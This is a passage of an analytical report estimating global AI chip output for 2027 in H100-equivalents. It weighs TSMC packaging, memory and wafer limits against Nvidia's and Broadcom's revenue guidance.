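| AI's share of 3 nm wafers | 86% | 60% | 52 | packaging |

The choice of H100e rating, which is a choice of unit, affects the result far more than anything else. Counting Rubin by its 8-bit speed nearly doubles the year's output without any extra wafers, packages or memory stacks. The forecast of 60 million H100e is well within capacity on that count, but slightly above it on the like-for-like 16-bit count. Replacing half the output with B300s lowers the total by 5 million H100e on the 16-bit count and by about 42 million on the 8-bit count, because each B300 then provides less than a third of a Rubin's computing power from the same amount of memory.

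Packaging yield comes second because it directly affects the most limiting input. Raising it from 80 to 95 percent would be enough to meet the forecast.

Easing an input that is not the scarcest does not raise output. Cutting each Rubin's memory to 192 GB raises the memory limit to about 91 million H100e, but output stays at 52 million because TSMC cannot package any more chips. Without that cut, extra packaging would raise output only to 61 million, where memory becomes the limit. Wafers would become the limit only if AI's share of 3 nm output fell below about 54 percent, and SemiAnalysis expected AI to take more than that even in 2026. The number of Rubins per wafer is more doubtful, because SemiAnalysis's figures imply about half the number assumed here.

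Some packaging outside TSMC now looks likely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia has signed agreements with SPIL and Amkor, two of the contractors that could take packaging work from TSMC, but it gives no quantities.

Chips made in China have to be added separately because their logic is made outside TSMC. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Huawei's shipments at 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 percent of the total for the five largest sellers. If shipments grew 2.5 times a year, they would add about 2 million H100e in 2027. According to *Europe 2031*, China has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power measured in H100e but 11.5 percent measured in gigawatts, because its hardware uses more electricity for the same work.

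### Turning Nvidia's revenue into chips

Chip designers' revenue guidance provides a second way to estimate output. Epoch AI divides revenue by each chip model's price, but this is hard to do for 2027 because Rubin's price is not public. Dividing by revenue per H100e is a rougher alternative.

Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. Interpolating between the quarters on either side gives data centre revenue of about $60 billion for those months, or roughly $20,000 per H100e. The revenue includes networking equipment and processors, so the figure per H100e is higher than the price of the accelerator alone.

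In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Rubin accounted for nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, or 19 percent of data centre revenue. If each Rubin brought in $80,000, which is $20,000 per H100e on the 16-bit count, Nvidia would have shipped about 250,000 of them.

Nvidia expects about $130 billion in revenue in the following quarter. finanzen.at's *Nvidia Could Generate $741 Billion in Revenue Next Year* (2026) calculates that this would bring revenue for fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, to $423.7 billion. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to 75 percent, which implies revenue of $741 billion. Fiscal 2028 runs from February 2027 to January 2028, so it nearly matches calendar 2027.

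Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, repeated the forecast of 75 percent revenue growth in fiscal 2028 on 1 December and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that she expected the same growth despite new US export controls. Nvidia's quarterly forecast already excludes data centre computing revenue from China.

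The $130 billion covers 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so weekly revenue would rise only about 4 percent from the previous quarter. Reaching $741 billion in fiscal 2028 would require weekly revenue to average about 50 percent more than in that 14-week quarter. Some of that growth has to come from capacity that suppliers have not opened yet.

Nvidia has contracted for much of that capacity. Its supply commitments reached $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of multiyear memory agreements. It expects to use $203 billion of them in fiscal 2028. At the profit margin it forecasts for that year, 72 to 73 percent, revenue of $741 billion would cost about $204 billion to produce (arithmetic). The two figures are only approximately comparable, since some parts Nvidia buys late in the year will go into chips it sells the next year. But they suggest that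 Nvidia has already ordered the supply needed to meet the revenue forecast.

Zuhair's *NVIDIA Sees Compute Revenue Exploding to $1 Trillion in Just Two Years* reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang projected more than $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 to 2027. At $20,000 per H100e, that is about 50 million H100e over three years. Nvidia's latest guidance supersedes this projection and exceeds $1.1 trillion for fiscal 2027 and 2028 alone.

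### Broadcom's revenue and gigawatts

Broadcom expects AI revenue of about $115 billion in the fiscal year ending in October 2027, up from an earlier forecast of over $100 billion, according to Reuters' *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026) gives about $58 billion for the previous fiscal year. Chief executive Hock Tan said that Broadcom had secured the supply for the 2027 figure and that demand was higher still.

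Broadcom's AI revenue of $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 roughly corresponds to the 2 million H100e of TPUs that Epoch AI estimates it shipped in the third quarter. That is about $8,400 per H100e, well below Nvidia's figure. At that rate, $115 billion would buy almost 14 million H100e, or 6 million TPUs with the v7's rating. Wolfe estimated Google's 2027 shipments at 5.1 million TPUs.

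The table combines the sellers. For AMD, Amazon and Huawei, the lower figure assumes sales stay at their late-2025 rate, and the higher figure assumes they grow by a factor of 2.5 each year.

| Million H100e (arithmetic) | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 18.5 | 34.5 |
| Broadcom | 7 | 14 |
| AMD, Amazon and Huawei | 2–4 | 2–11 |
| Total | 28–30 | 51–59 |

The 2026 total agrees with the sales trend of 29 million. The 2027 total ranges from just below the packaging limit of 52 million to just below Dean's 60 million. Nvidia's share of the 2027 total would need about 1.03 million CoWoS wafers if made as Rubins, and Broadcom's would need about 0.42 million if made as TPUs. Together they would use 1.45 million of the 1.57 million wafers in the central case, leaving little for AMD and Amazon unless contractors or Intel package some of the chips. If Nvidia needs 1.2 million wafers in 2027,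 as forecast, even less would be left.

Broadcom also describes its orders in gigawatts, which are harder to convert into chip counts. Reuters lists more than 10 GW for Anthropic, over 5 GW for OpenAI and 3 GW for Meta through 2028. The 5 GW of TPUs that Anthropic plans to add in 2027 would equal about 4.5 million H100e at the 890 H100e per megawatt of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that 15 million H100e need over 10 GW, which implies up to 1,500 H100e per megawatt, or up to 7.5 million for Anthropic's 5 GW. Newer chips provide more H100e per megawatt, so any fixed ratio is unreliable. Revenue is the better starting point for a 2027 chip count because it is tied to a stated year.

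### If the two estimates disagree

The sellers' estimate assumes that revenue per H100e stays constant, but it could fall or rise. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If that continued, Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2028 would correspond to around 50 million H100e instead of 34.5 million, and the world total would be well above what TSMC can package on the 16-bit count. But Nvidia plans to raise prices in fiscal 2028 because its suppliers are charging more. If a Rubin brought in $100,000 instead of $80,000, Nvidia's total would fall to about 28 million H100e.

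If sellers' revenue implies more chips than the components allow, the most likely explanation is a higher price per chip. Other products could also account for some of the difference, since Kress expects revenue from Nvidia's processors to more than double in fiscal 2028. TSMC and its contractors may also have more packaging capacity than analysts estimate. Nvidia reports its commitments in dollars, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Counts of Rubin shipments would help, as would TSMC's revenue from 3 nm wafers two or three months earlier.

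If sellers' revenue implies fewer chips, either the factories have spare output, chips are piling up unsold, or the sellers are being cautious. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) gives some support to the last explanation. It reports that Tan told analysts "We can ship significantly more" but doubted whether customers would install the chips on time. If he is right, more chips would be waiting for data centres than the one-quarter lag allows. With a two-quarter lag, about 69 million of the 99 million H100e in the stock would be running at the end of 2027 in the central case.
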